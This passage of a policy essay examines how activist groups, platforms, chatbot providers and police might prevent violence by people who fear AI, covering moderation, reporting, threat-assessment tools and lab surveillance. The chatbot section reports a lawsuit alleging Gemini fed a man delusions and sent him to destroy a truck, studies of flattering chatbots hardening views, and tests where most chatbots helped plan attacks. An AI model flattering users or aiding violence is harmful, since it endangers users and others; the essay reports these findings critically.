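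It was also his second expulsion. PauseAI had already forced him out for wanting to break the law, which left him among people with looser rules. After they expelled him too, he had no group.

The historical evidence on punishing violence is mixed. The BNP banned Combat 18, a violent group it had originally set up to protect its own events. Busher and colleagues found that Combat 18 became more violent as the party's moderates lost influence, although much of that violence was against rivals within the far right. By contrast, nobody repeated the pub arson after the ALF's supporters withheld their money. We can't be sure that the punishment caused what followed in either case.

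At first after his expulsion, Kirchner was still in contact with the people who knew him best. They spoke to him on Thursday, looked for him on Friday and kept searching for weeks. In a public statement, they told him that they cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not "crossed a line you can't come back from". It is unclear whether he still saw them as allies. He may have left because of the expulsion, the court case, fear of arrest or despair.

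A safer approach would be for the group to take away a person's membership, role, passwords and access to money, while one or two people he trusts keep talking to him every day, if they can do so safely. Anyone he has assaulted should not be one of them. This judgement is based on one case, and nobody knows whether this approach would have kept Kirchner in Oakland.

### What PauseAI's moderators could have seen

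PauseAI had far less information about Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. He joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events and took part in no campaigns.

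Goldman reported that one message, from 3 December 2025, said it was nearly midnight and time to act. PauseAI's statement didn't identify the message its moderators had flagged. Campaigners also say it is time to act when they want people to come to a march, so a moderator who reported every such message to the police would report many harmless people. Based on those 34 messages, a warning was reasonable.

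Stop AI had a better clue on its forum, where Moreno-Gama asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to the group, someone answered with a firm "yes", and he never posted there again. The answer was correct and kept violent talk off the forum, but it also ended the conversation when he might have said more. Many people who ask that question just want to know the rules, so it would not have justified calling the police. But a moderator could have sent him a private message asking why he wanted to know.

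Most lone actors tell someone about their intentions, so a forum that instantly bans users for violent talk may lose its chance to hear more. Leaving such talk in public view is worse, because other members may come to think it is normal. Moderators can hide a message, save a copy and talk to its author before deciding on a ban.

Groups should make it a rule to preserve the record before they ban someone or distance themselves from him. After the attack, PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama, and a moderator started deleting his messages, as the group usually did with banned users. Colleagues stopped the deletion once they realised that investigators might need the messages. Techdirt describes a similar mistake by a podcast host, who took his 2024 interview with Kirchner offline after Kirchner vanished.

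### Why people hesitate to report a friend

Friends and relatives often know more than any moderator, but they have to decide whether they believe what they hear and whom to tell.

The cases of Kaczynski and Kirchner suggest why that is so hard. Someone who remembers how the government broke its agreement with David Kaczynski may reasonably fear that a report will destroy the person they want to help. Members of Stop AI had to call a police force that had detained some of them, and their first call seemed to achieve nothing. Activists may also worry about their group's reputation. After the Altman attack, one of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that some members were anxious about being associated with it.

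A good reporting system would reduce these fears. PauseAI has a safeguarding protocol with several useful features:

- A named person receives concerns, and moderators have to pass on any they come across.
- Members don't need to be certain before they report something.
- The group forbids retaliation, and a report made in good faith is never treated as false just because it turns out to be mistaken.
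- Whoever hears a concern must be honest that they may have to share it.
- Responses range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban or a referral to the authorities, so a report doesn't automatically mean calling the police.

The last of these probably matters most, since a worried friend is more likely to ask for a conversation than an arrest. However, PauseAI wrote the protocol to protect its own participants from harassment, abuse and similar harms. Its warning signs include distress, isolation and sudden changes in behaviour, but not threats to outsiders. Someone worried that a member might attack a lab could use the same contact, but the list wouldn't prompt them to.

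PauseAI could fix this with a short addition covering threats against named people, attempts to get weapons or money for an attack, and statements that non-violence has failed. It should also name the outside contact for complaints about senior leaders, whom the protocol promises but lists as "to be confirmed". In Stop AI's case, the person causing concern was a founder, so members might have needed such a contact.

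### Which measures have evidence behind them

The evidence for the measures below comes from history, surveys and reasoning from individual cases. None of it compares similar groups with and without a given measure.

| Measure | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules against violence | History of the ALF and other movements | Members can reinterpret the rules or leave |
| Protest training | Examples of groups that coached members not to react to provocation | Doesn't reach someone planning an attack alone |
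| Trained moderators | Reasoning from the Moreno-Gama case | They see only a few messages from most people |
| A named contact for concerns | Studies showing that lone actors often reveal their plans | People may still not report them |
| Mental-health support | Higher rates of some serious illnesses among lone actors | Most people who need it are not dangerous, and some attackers are not ill |
| Shared decisions | The unilateralist's curse | Can leave nobody clearly in charge |
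| Lawful work with real influence | A survey linking loss of faith in politics to growing support for violence | The link may not be causal |

Written rules are easy to adopt, and they make it easier to act when someone breaks them. PauseAI US has volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain non-violent, and it turns away protest signs with images such as blood. Leaders have to follow the rules too. Stop AI has said it doesn't allow even jokes about violence, but Techdirt reported that its co-founder Guido Reichstadter wrote in September 2024 that many AI developers would be shot if people took precautions proportional to the danger those developers posed. He has consistently described his own protests as non-violent, but a newcomer who read his 2024 remark could fairly wonder how seriously the group took its rule.

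Mental-health support is worth offering whether or not it prevents violence, because thinking that everyone you love will soon die is miserable. One supporter of Stop AI, who had fallen into a deep depression as a young anti-nuclear protester, sometimes told Kirchner to take a breath. Groups can add to this kind of friendship by keeping a list of therapists who won't dismiss fears about AI and helping to pay for people who can't afford therapy. They should not use this support to look for future attackers, because members would stop talking openly. Treatment is also no guarantee against violence. Moreno-Gama was already seeing a psychiatrist before the alleged attack, according to his lawyer.

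Members also need a life outside the cause. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) described young people "upending their lives" and leaving careers to fight AI. One brake on violence that Busher and colleagues identified is the absence of pressure to cut ties with people outside the movement. A group can encourage new members to keep their jobs, see their families and take weeks off. Ties outside the movement would also give them somewhere to go if they had to leave.

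Stop AI now has five co-leaders. Sharing power makes it harder for one desperate person to draw a group into violence, and if two people had been required to approve any spending, Hall would not have had to refuse Kirchner alone. But Busher and colleagues expect most organisational brakes on violence to work worst in groups with weak leadership or none, and five leaders may each assume that another has called the police. One person should therefore be responsible for acting on threats, even if the group shares other decisions, with a deputy who can act if that person is the source of the threat.

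Lawful work is probably the best way to address the despair itself, since Kirchner reportedly gave up on non-violence because the movement was too slow. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's co-leaders, told Goldman that non-violent organising mattered even more after the Altman attack, "to give people something other than violence to do". But an anxious member will notice if the work achieves nothing, so groups can give people tasks with visible results, such as getting a meeting with a local representative or an answer to a question about a bill. PauseAI says some decision-makers first learn about AI risk from constituents who support the group, so such a meeting is a sensible place for a frightened newcomer to start.

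## What online platforms and chatbot providers can do

PauseAI's moderators could read 34 messages from Daniel Moreno-Gama, and Stop AI's moderators could read his question about violence. Discord hosted both groups' forums and could have connected his messages across them. Large platforms and chatbot providers have far more information about a worrying user than volunteer moderators do. But nearly all of their millions of users are harmless, so they can't find attackers by screening for opinions.

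### How hostility to technology spreads

Extremists who want to destroy modern technology use social media to spread their message. In a November 2026 essay for GNET, Jordyn Abrams describes two forms of this content. In the first, the only aim is to destroy the industrial system or a single technology such as AI. In the second, existing extremist movements take up complaints about technology while pursuing a different goal. She argues that someone angry about AI could be drawn to either.

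Abrams relies on examples, so her essay can't show how many people see this material or how many of them become violent. She also accepts that much of the anger behind it is legitimate. That makes moderation hard, because a post about workplace surveillance might come from a trade unionist or from someone planning arson.

Deleting posts by keyword would mostly remove lawful criticism. A filter for posts about AI and human extinction would catch the 2023 statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed. It would probably also catch the 2015 blog post, quoted by Platformer, in which Sam Altman wrote that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". But it would miss Moreno-Gama's message about midnight and the time to act, which mentioned neither AI nor extinction.

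Automated systems make mistakes even on easier tasks. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that in 2026 Discord's system for matching images against known harmful material wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over pictures of grids such as chessboards. Staff were supposed to check the matches first, and Discord blamed a bug for the bans. A campaigner who loses an account this way may conclude that peaceful speech is pointless. Mauro Lubrano told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns about technology can fuel resentment and, at the margins, more extreme behaviour.

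### Removing accounts and communities

The best evidence for removing forums comes from those built around hatred. In 2015 Reddit closed several forums, including one that mocked fat people and one devoted to racism against black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that many of these two forums' users left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

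Users who leave a platform may become more extreme elsewhere. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, from Reddit to websites of their own. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers. But the r/The_Donald users who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

Neither study measured violence. Shrinking the audience clearly helps if the danger is mass recruitment, but it helps less if the danger is a lone actor, who might be among the few who become more extreme. Removal makes sense for a forum that celebrates attacks on AI developers, but closing PauseAI's server would have been a mistake, since its moderators warned Moreno-Gama about an ambiguous message. PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. The group has an interest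 in saying so, but the argument is consistent with the research on internal brakes.

### Recommendations, redirected searches and prebunking

Platforms can also leave a post up but stop recommending it. YouTube said in 2019 that changes to its recommendations had cut by 70% the time Americans spent watching recommended "borderline" videos from channels they didn't subscribe to. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure changes in belief. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the browsing of 1,181 Americans and found that people who didn't subscribe to extremist channels rarely saw recommendations for them. Most of those channels' viewers already held resentful views and arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites. Limiting recommendations may therefore have little effect on the most committed viewers.

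It could also reduce the reach of lawful speech. The videos that Moreno-Gama said had persuaded him, for example, came from people who campaign lawfully. A platform would have better grounds for limiting videos that glorify people who attack executives.

Redirection means showing alternative material to people who search for extremist content. In a 2016 pilot, Google's Jigsaw unit and its partners placed advertisements beside the results of searches related to Islamic State, linking to videos that undercut the group's propaganda. In eight weeks the advertisements reached about 320,000 people, who watched roughly half a million minutes of video, an average of less than two minutes each. These figures don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. To help prevent AI-related violence, platforms could show a crisis line or a lawful way to campaign to people who search for praise of an attacker.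 A search for "AI extinction" should bring up ordinary results, because most people who type it are just curious.

Prebunking teaches people to recognise manipulation before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short video ads on YouTube about manipulative techniques such as false dilemmas. Within a day, viewers were about 5% better at identifying the techniques than people who had not seen the ads. In an experiment with 357 people, Kurt Braddock found that a warning about extremist propaganda made participants less willing to support the group that produced it.

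These effects are small or short-term, but prebunking is cheap and doesn't require anyone to identify future attackers. A video for people who fear AI should explain how someone might goad them into violence, without discussing the size of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky did this informally when he warned frightened readers that people who taunt them expect to benefit from an attack.

### Discord's ban of Moreno-Gama

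On 13 April 2026, three days after Moreno-Gama's arrest, Discord said it had banned him for "off-platform behavior" (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). He was already in jail, so the ban could not have prevented the attack.

The ban was consistent with company policy. Under Discord's *Addressing Harmful off Platform Behavior* (2022), staff consider conduct outside the platform only in the gravest cases, such as threats or acts of violence, and only with credible evidence. That evidence can be police action, reporting by a reputable news outlet or a public post that staff can confidently attribute to the user. These limits protect people from rumours and false reports. But police action and news coverage often come only after an attack, so the policy is of limited use for preventing violence.

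Moreno-Gama's December 2025 message and his question to Stop AI justified at most a warning or a private conversation. The clearest signal was his remark to podcast producers about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", which referred to a killing and a type of victim (quoted in The Independent, *Sam Altman suspect called for ‘Luigi’ing some tech CEOs’ months before attack*, 2026). If someone had reported it to Discord, trained staff would have had good reason to review his account.

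They might still have decided he was harmless. In the podcast interview he said that violence was "not practical" and that people had to exhaust peaceful means first. That was reassuring in January, but it left violence open as a later option for someone who had written that it was nearly midnight. A reviewer who saw the remark, the question and the message together would have had more reason to worry than anyone who saw only one.

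The review could have led to a milder restriction than a ban. Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users* describes how Discord can temporarily limit what a user does, such as blocking someone who posts gore from uploading media. But restricting an account doesn't address plans made offline. In a case like this, the useful step would have been for a trained person to contact him or decide whether to alert the police, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

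### Whether chatbots strengthen or weaken extreme beliefs

Unlike a forum, a chatbot generates its own replies, and it can argue with a user for hours. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tested whether such conversations could reduce belief in conspiracy theories. In their experiments, 2,190 Americans described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

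Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In three experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model increased belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it reduced belief when told to argue against it. Instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

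Many chatbots tend to agree with their users. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 3,285 people that short conversations with a flattering chatbot made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect, but people preferred the flattering one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery.

Those conversations were brief. Researchers could not ethically spend weeks pushing someone towards violence, so the evidence about long conversations comes mostly from individual cases and company statements. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in longer conversations. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* describes a lawsuit by the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died in 2025. The family alleges that Google's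 Gemini convinced him that federal agents were watching him and sent him to Miami's airport to destroy a truck. No truck appeared, and he later killed himself. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its models were "not perfect".

If the allegations are true, a chatbot helped give a violent purpose to a man who had none before. The case involves an alleged delusion about conscious AI, not a fear of extinction, and one lawsuit can't show how often this happens.

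Other tests measure whether chatbots help someone who already wants to cause harm. In tests published in March 2026 and covered in Android Authority's *Only one major AI chatbot actively pushed back on violent attack planning*, eight of ten major chatbots would help a simulated user plan an attack, and only Claude actively discouraged the user. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in longer conversations that May and June, and roughly one in three attempts produced harmful content. Both sets of tests measured how chatbots respond to testers, so they don't show how chatbots affect users' beliefs.

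No published experiment appears to have tested chatbots on people who would consider violence over AI. The conspiracy studies are an imperfect guide, because the risk of extinction from AI is a disputed forecast that many experts take seriously. An AI company that trained its chatbot to talk users out of believing in that risk would be using its product to defend its business. A better aim is to challenge the idea that fear of AI justifies violence. The chatbot could ask what an attack would achieve, point out that other labs would carry on, and suggest someone to talk to, without treating the user's fear as absurd.

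### When chatbot companies contact the police

A case in which OpenAI did not contact the police strongly influenced its current rules. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, according to DW. An automated system had flagged the account, but staff who reviewed it found no credible and imminent planning.

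The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the killer had used a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. Under the revised rules O'Leary described, OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer an account to the police. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the banned account under these rules.

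A looser threshold for police referrals catches more real threats, but also more people who are joking, writing fiction or venting. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. With hundreds of millions of users, that is at most about one referral per million. Outsiders can't tell whether this is too many or too few without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed or what police found. Staffing may matter as much as the threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

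According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI also announced in October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and would answer more cautiously when recent chats contained warning signs. OpenAI is working on ways to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence. Ending a chat stops the chatbot from reinforcing the fixation, but like an instant forum ban, it may also cut off someone who was about to reveal more. A human reviewer should read such a conversation soon after it ends.

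Anthropic also refers users to the police. In October 2026, Florida deputies arrested a woman who had allegedly told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). Automated monitoring had flagged her messages, and human reviewers read them before the company called the police. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) objects that the company publishes no threshold for contacting the police, but doesn't argue that it should have kept quiet. The company's policies explain what it may do, but not who decides or how quickly.

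### Companies that judge threats against themselves

When a user threatens an AI company through its own chatbot, the company is both the alleged victim and the main witness, and it holds the evidence. Anthropic reported threats against its staff to San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats came through Claude or customer support. Each time, Anthropic gave police identifying details such as names and billing addresses, even when its security staff doubted the threat.

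Anthropic's treatment of these users looks inconsistent. In June an Oklahoma man angry about a refund wrote that he would bring a gun to the office. A security employee found that he had a history of violent crime and considered the threat credible, but the man says he still uses Claude. In August another user wrote that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "in his sights". The employee who spoke to police was not worried for his own safety, yet Anthropic banned that user, who says he was joking.

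According to Brinsa, the August threat came on a Friday and Anthropic told the police the following Tuesday. That was dangerously slow if the threat was real. If staff thought it was empty, they could still justify reporting it so there would be a record if the man made another threat, but they had less reason to hand over his details. Common Dreams adds that police did not receive the transcripts, which would have let them judge the threat for themselves.

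None of these users is known to have mentioned extinction. Still, people who fear AI companies are especially likely to distrust a company's judgement of its critics. If they think an angry complaint could lead to a police visit, some will stop confiding in chatbots or use a model on their own computer, where no company would see a real threat. The same conflict of interest exists on social media, because Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and both develop advanced AI.

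Independent reviewers could test whether a company refers weaker threats to the police when it is the target than when the target is a school or a private individual. They could take a sample of conversations, including some that the company did not refer, hide the target's name, decide which ones justified a call to the police, and compare their decisions with the company's. The review should take place after any urgent referrals, so that it doesn't delay them, and it would need strict privacy rules because the reviewers would be reading strangers' chats.

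Outsiders can currently check only part of what platforms and chatbot providers do. Steel and colleagues could test chatbots by posing as users, but they could not see referral decisions. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, people can take disputes over deleted posts to outside bodies such as User Rights (mentioned by Techdirt), but platforms don't have to accept those bodies' decisions. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. OpenAI could start by including the number of its police referrals that involved threats against the company.

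## Threat assessment, policing and lawful critics of AI

A report from a friend, a moderator or a chatbot company can prevent violence only if someone competent acts on it. Threat assessment means judging from a person's conduct whether they are moving towards violence, and acting to prevent it. Assessors start with someone who has already said or done something worrying, so they avoid most of the false alarms that would come from screening everyone who fears AI.

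### From first report to follow-up

A case usually goes through six stages:

1. **Report.** Someone passes on a worrying remark or act, and the team records the exact words, the date and who heard them.
2. **Triage.** The team decides whether anyone is in immediate danger. If so, it calls the police and warns the target.
3. **Inquiry.** The team talks to people who know the person and looks for past violence, attempts to get weapons, recent losses and visits to the target.
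4. **Assessment.** The team judges whether the person is getting closer to an attack and what is holding them back.
5. **Management.** The response may be a conversation, psychiatric treatment, help with housing, a court order or an arrest.
6. **Follow-up.** The team sets a date to look again, and closes the case if the danger has passed.

In *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence*, published in Justice Trends, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy recommends teams drawn from several professions. A police officer may know that someone has bought a gun, and a doctor may know that he has stopped taking his medication. Together, these facts are more alarming than either is alone. Meloy also favours regional teams that can follow a case across police boundaries. Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled from Texas to California before the attack on Sam Altman's home.

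### Making a threat and posing one

Many people who make threats never intend to carry them out, and attackers often don't threaten their targets first. In the 1990s the US Secret Service studied 83 people who had attacked or nearly attacked a prominent American. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, but about two-thirds had said or written something suggesting they were considering an attack. Moreno-Gama is not known to have threatened Altman directly before April 2026, though he had talked to podcast producers about attacking technology executives.

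An assessor has to judge a threat by what else the person is doing. On 29 July 2026, a Claude user wrote that they would bomb Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon. According to The San Francisco Focal, the company told the police the next day, and its analyst said he did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. An assessor can't use that reasoning to prevent an attack, because it applies only after the deadline has passed.

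Meloy developed TRAP-18, the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, to help professionals decide which cases are most urgent. It has 18 items. Ten are long-term characteristics, such as a personal grievance, an ideology, dependence on an online community and a mental disorder. The other eight are warning behaviours that suggest an attack may be close:

- **Pathway:** researching, planning or preparing an attack.
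- **Fixation:** a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages work and relationships.
- **Identification:** seeing oneself as a soldier for the cause or modelling oneself on an earlier attacker.
- **Novel aggression:** a first act of violence unrelated to the planned attack.
- **Energy burst:** a sudden increase in activity connected with the target.
- **Leakage:** telling other people about the intention to attack.
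- **Last resort:** signs that the person thinks time has run out and only violence is left.
- **Direct threat:** a threat sent to the target or the police.

The two kinds of item help distinguish Wynd Kaufmyn from Sam Kirchner of Stop AI. Kaufmyn had a grievance and an ideology, as thousands of lawful campaigners do. Kirchner's alleged assault would count as novel aggression, and his reported rejection of non-violence might be a sign of last resort. The last-resort item needs particular care with people who fear AI, because many peaceful campaigners also say that time is running out.

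### How accurate the tools are

No one knows how often these tools wrongly flag a harmless person. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of six tools, with 1,106 participants in total. None assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Only one reported the figures needed to calculate error rates, and it compared different kinds of attacker with one another, not with peaceful people.

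TRAP-18 has the most research behind it. Across four studies of 238 people, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with extremist violence. That is suspiciously high, because the correlation for the HCR-20, a well-established tool for predicting violence by psychiatric patients, is about 0.40. The correlations in the four studies also ranged from 0.21 to 0.82, and in the study with the highest correlation, only two of the 44 participants had committed extremist violence.

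Hindsight may have inflated the scores. A researcher who knows that someone carried out an attack may read an ambiguous message as a warning, as anyone now reading Moreno-Gama's remark about midnight is likely to do. Meloy was also an author of most of the TRAP-18 studies and may receive royalties from sales of the tool. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues don't suggest misconduct, but they want independent researchers to repeat the work.

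Different assessors may also score the same person differently. Agreement is often measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two experienced researchers using the ERG22+, a British prison service tool, had an agreement of 0.93 across 50 cases. When 33 trained practitioners used it on two cases, agreement was only 0.47 for one and 0.59 for the other. In a Dutch study of another tool, the VERA-2R, researchers with full court files agreed more closely, though six of the tool's indicators were still unreliable (Duits and Kempes, 2023, *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*).

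When one team tried to score TRAP-18 from public sources alone, they lacked the information for 11 of its 18 items more often than not. An analyst at an AI lab reading a stranger's posts would have the same problem, but the person's friend or housemate could fill many of the gaps.

Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that nobody should base an important security decision on these tools alone, though they still consider the tools useful as checklists. That seems right, since a team can use a checklist to remember to ask about weapons or a recent job loss even if the total score means little. A high score would be a poor reason to put someone under surveillance for months.

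### How labs have protected their staff

OpenAI's lockdown over Kirchner in November 2025 was an emergency measure, but some labs already had permanent protection. Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, according to *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026). In 2025 it spent $2.75 million protecting Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and $1.29 million protecting Daniela Amodei, its president. The measures included bodyguards, home surveillance and cars with drivers. Meta spent about $22.5 million protecting Mark Zuckerberg, excluding aircraft, so guarding a technology executive is not in itself evidence of an unusual threat from people who fear AI.

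Threats against AI companies and their staff became more visible in 2026. In April a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". That month another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children online and accused the company of stealing his work. Liferaft, a security intelligence firm that sells protection against such threats, said that online threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May. That figure does not show how many threats there were.

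Bodyguards mostly protect executives, while receptionists and guards are most likely to meet an attacker at an office door. In September 2026 the guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's sites authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Labs have a safety reason to pay guards enough to stay, because experienced guards are more likely to know which visitors have caused trouble before.

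Labs have also hired security specialists, but not always because of activists. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs recruiting from American intelligence agencies to prevent theft by foreign governments. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*, summarising a Guardian report, says major AI firms are also hiring counter-terrorism experts.

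### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company listed activism as a "global threat". Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* made stronger claims. Both stories followed an investigation for *The American Prospect* by Daniel Boguslaw, who relied on job adverts, a 2025 podcast with two Anthropic security managers and the company's remarks to the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

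Anthropic's job adverts partly confirm this. *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* is an advert for someone to build an intelligence programme and track threats including terrorism, crime, activism and spying by foreign states. According to the advert, a separate team assesses individuals and groups who may endanger staff. *Protective Intelligence Specialist* describes that work, which includes searching social media and investigating "persons of interest". Anthropic wants applicants with experience of the WAVR-21, a tool for assessing the risk of workplace violence.

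| Activity | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking individuals whose behaviour causes concern | Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had a "person-of-interest process" | In use by July 2026 |
| Following protests near executives | A manager described an alert from Samdesk, an outside company | Used at least once |
| A company-wide intelligence programme that covers activism | Job advert | Being built |
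| Predicting incidents before they happen | A manager called this a goal in the podcast | An aim |
| Keeping files on peaceful activists | No published evidence | Not established |

The podcast example was fairly mundane. Samdesk gave Anthropic an hour's warning that organisers had moved a protest forward, and security staff took an executive into a hotel by a service entrance. Avoiding a crowd doesn't interfere with anyone's right to protest and may prevent a confrontation. The term "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's, not the company's.

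The adverts still give critics a reason to worry, because they list activism, which is lawful, alongside terrorism. This could encourage analysts to treat activism as a danger in itself. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by publishing what makes someone a person of interest, how long it keeps the records and who outside the security team checks them. It could also say that attending a protest or predicting human extinction is never enough to open a file on someone.

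### Police attention to opponents of AI

Governments can do much more to a critic than a company can. Abrams (2026) says in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that American police have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat. The FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively, which is different because it concerns crimes.

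Boguslaw warns that the attention could grow if the US government designates AI as critical infrastructure, as the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged. He expects labs would then get more government intelligence and more influence over what officials consider a threat. A designation could also help a data centre recover from sabotage, so the objection is mainly to how officials might use it against protesters.

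Under President Trump, US policy on domestic terrorism has focused on the far left. NSPM-7, a memorandum he signed in September 2025, directs the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate organised political violence. It links that violence to anti-fascism and lists anti-capitalism among the views behind it.

A focus on political ideology is poorly suited to AI-related violence. Moreno-Gama's politics had moved from right to left before he became interested in AI, so they would have been a poor guide to his intentions. A peaceful campaigner who criticises AI companies' profits could look anti-capitalist to an investigator. Opposition to data centres also comes from both parties.

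### The case for broad monitoring

Some people favour monitoring because attackers often give their targets no warning. Meloy points out that early planning is hard to detect, and he wants organisations to be able to gather intelligence online and in person once someone's behaviour causes concern. He says they must respect constitutional rights but shouldn't overestimate privacy, since much of the material is public.

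A company that ignores a warning may also be liable if someone is hurt. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for Anthropic for this reason. But according to Common Dreams, he told The San Francisco Standard that as AI companies become more hated, they face more pressure to report people the police shouldn't be investigating.

These are good arguments for following up worrying behaviour wherever it appears, but much weaker ones for watching a whole movement. Meloy's own recommendation begins with "concerning individuals and behaviors", a standard that a Discord message about killing executives would meet but membership of PauseAI would not.

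### The case against it

Broad monitoring would mostly flag harmless people. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues list the consequences of overestimating risk, including stigma, unjustified repression and money wasted on interventions that may do harm.

After the attacks of September 2001, New York's police tried something similar with Muslims. A unit mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and sent officers to listen to conversations in cafés and mosques. Thomas Galati, a senior officer, said in testimony made public in 2012 that the unit's reports had not produced any leads in the six years he had been in charge. The department closed the unit in 2014.

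Broad monitoring can also discourage the people best placed to give a warning from doing so. Tom Tyler, Stephen Schulhofer and Aziz Huq (2010) interviewed 300 Muslim Americans in and around New York and found that those who thought the police behaved fairly were more willing to help them and to report suspicious activity. The survey measured only what people said they would do. Still, the Stop AI members who reported Kirchner might hesitate next time if they thought reporting someone would put all of them under surveillance.

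Lubrano wants businesses, universities and government agencies to share intelligence about threats to people who work in technology, but he also wants officials to engage with lawful critics. He argues that repressing the critics' concerns would confirm what the most radical activists already say about the state. Nobody has tested this prediction on opponents of AI.

### Whether repression deters or backfires

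The best-known test comes from Northern Ireland. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte (2009) estimated whether new attacks became more or less likely after each of six British measures against political violence between 1969 and 1992, including internment without trial. Overall, they found more evidence of backlash than of deterrence. The risk of new attacks fell significantly after only one measure, Operation Motorman in 1972, when the army retook districts that paramilitary groups controlled.

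The study does not establish what would happen with AI. Governments often introduce harsh measures when violence is already rising, which can make the measures look harmful. The armed groups in Northern Ireland also had weapons, money and many sympathisers, while a lone actor who fears AI has no armed group to join or neighbourhood to shelter him. But a backlash needs only a few people to conclude that lawful protest is pointless, as some activists against Huntingdon Life Sciences seem to have done after the crackdown on their campaign.

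These cases, together with the arrests of the arsonists in Operation Backfire, support targeted enforcement. Arresting an arsonist stops that person from setting another fire, but arresting or watching peaceful members of the same movement prevents no crime and gives them a new grievance.

### Britain's Prevent programme

Prevent is the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists. Teachers, doctors and other public employees refer people they are worried about, and a panel can offer voluntary support such as mentoring through a scheme called Channel. In the year to March 2024 there were almost 7,000 referrals, and fewer than one in ten led to that support. Some of the other referrals were still justified because the person needed different help, but many families went through an alarming process for little benefit.

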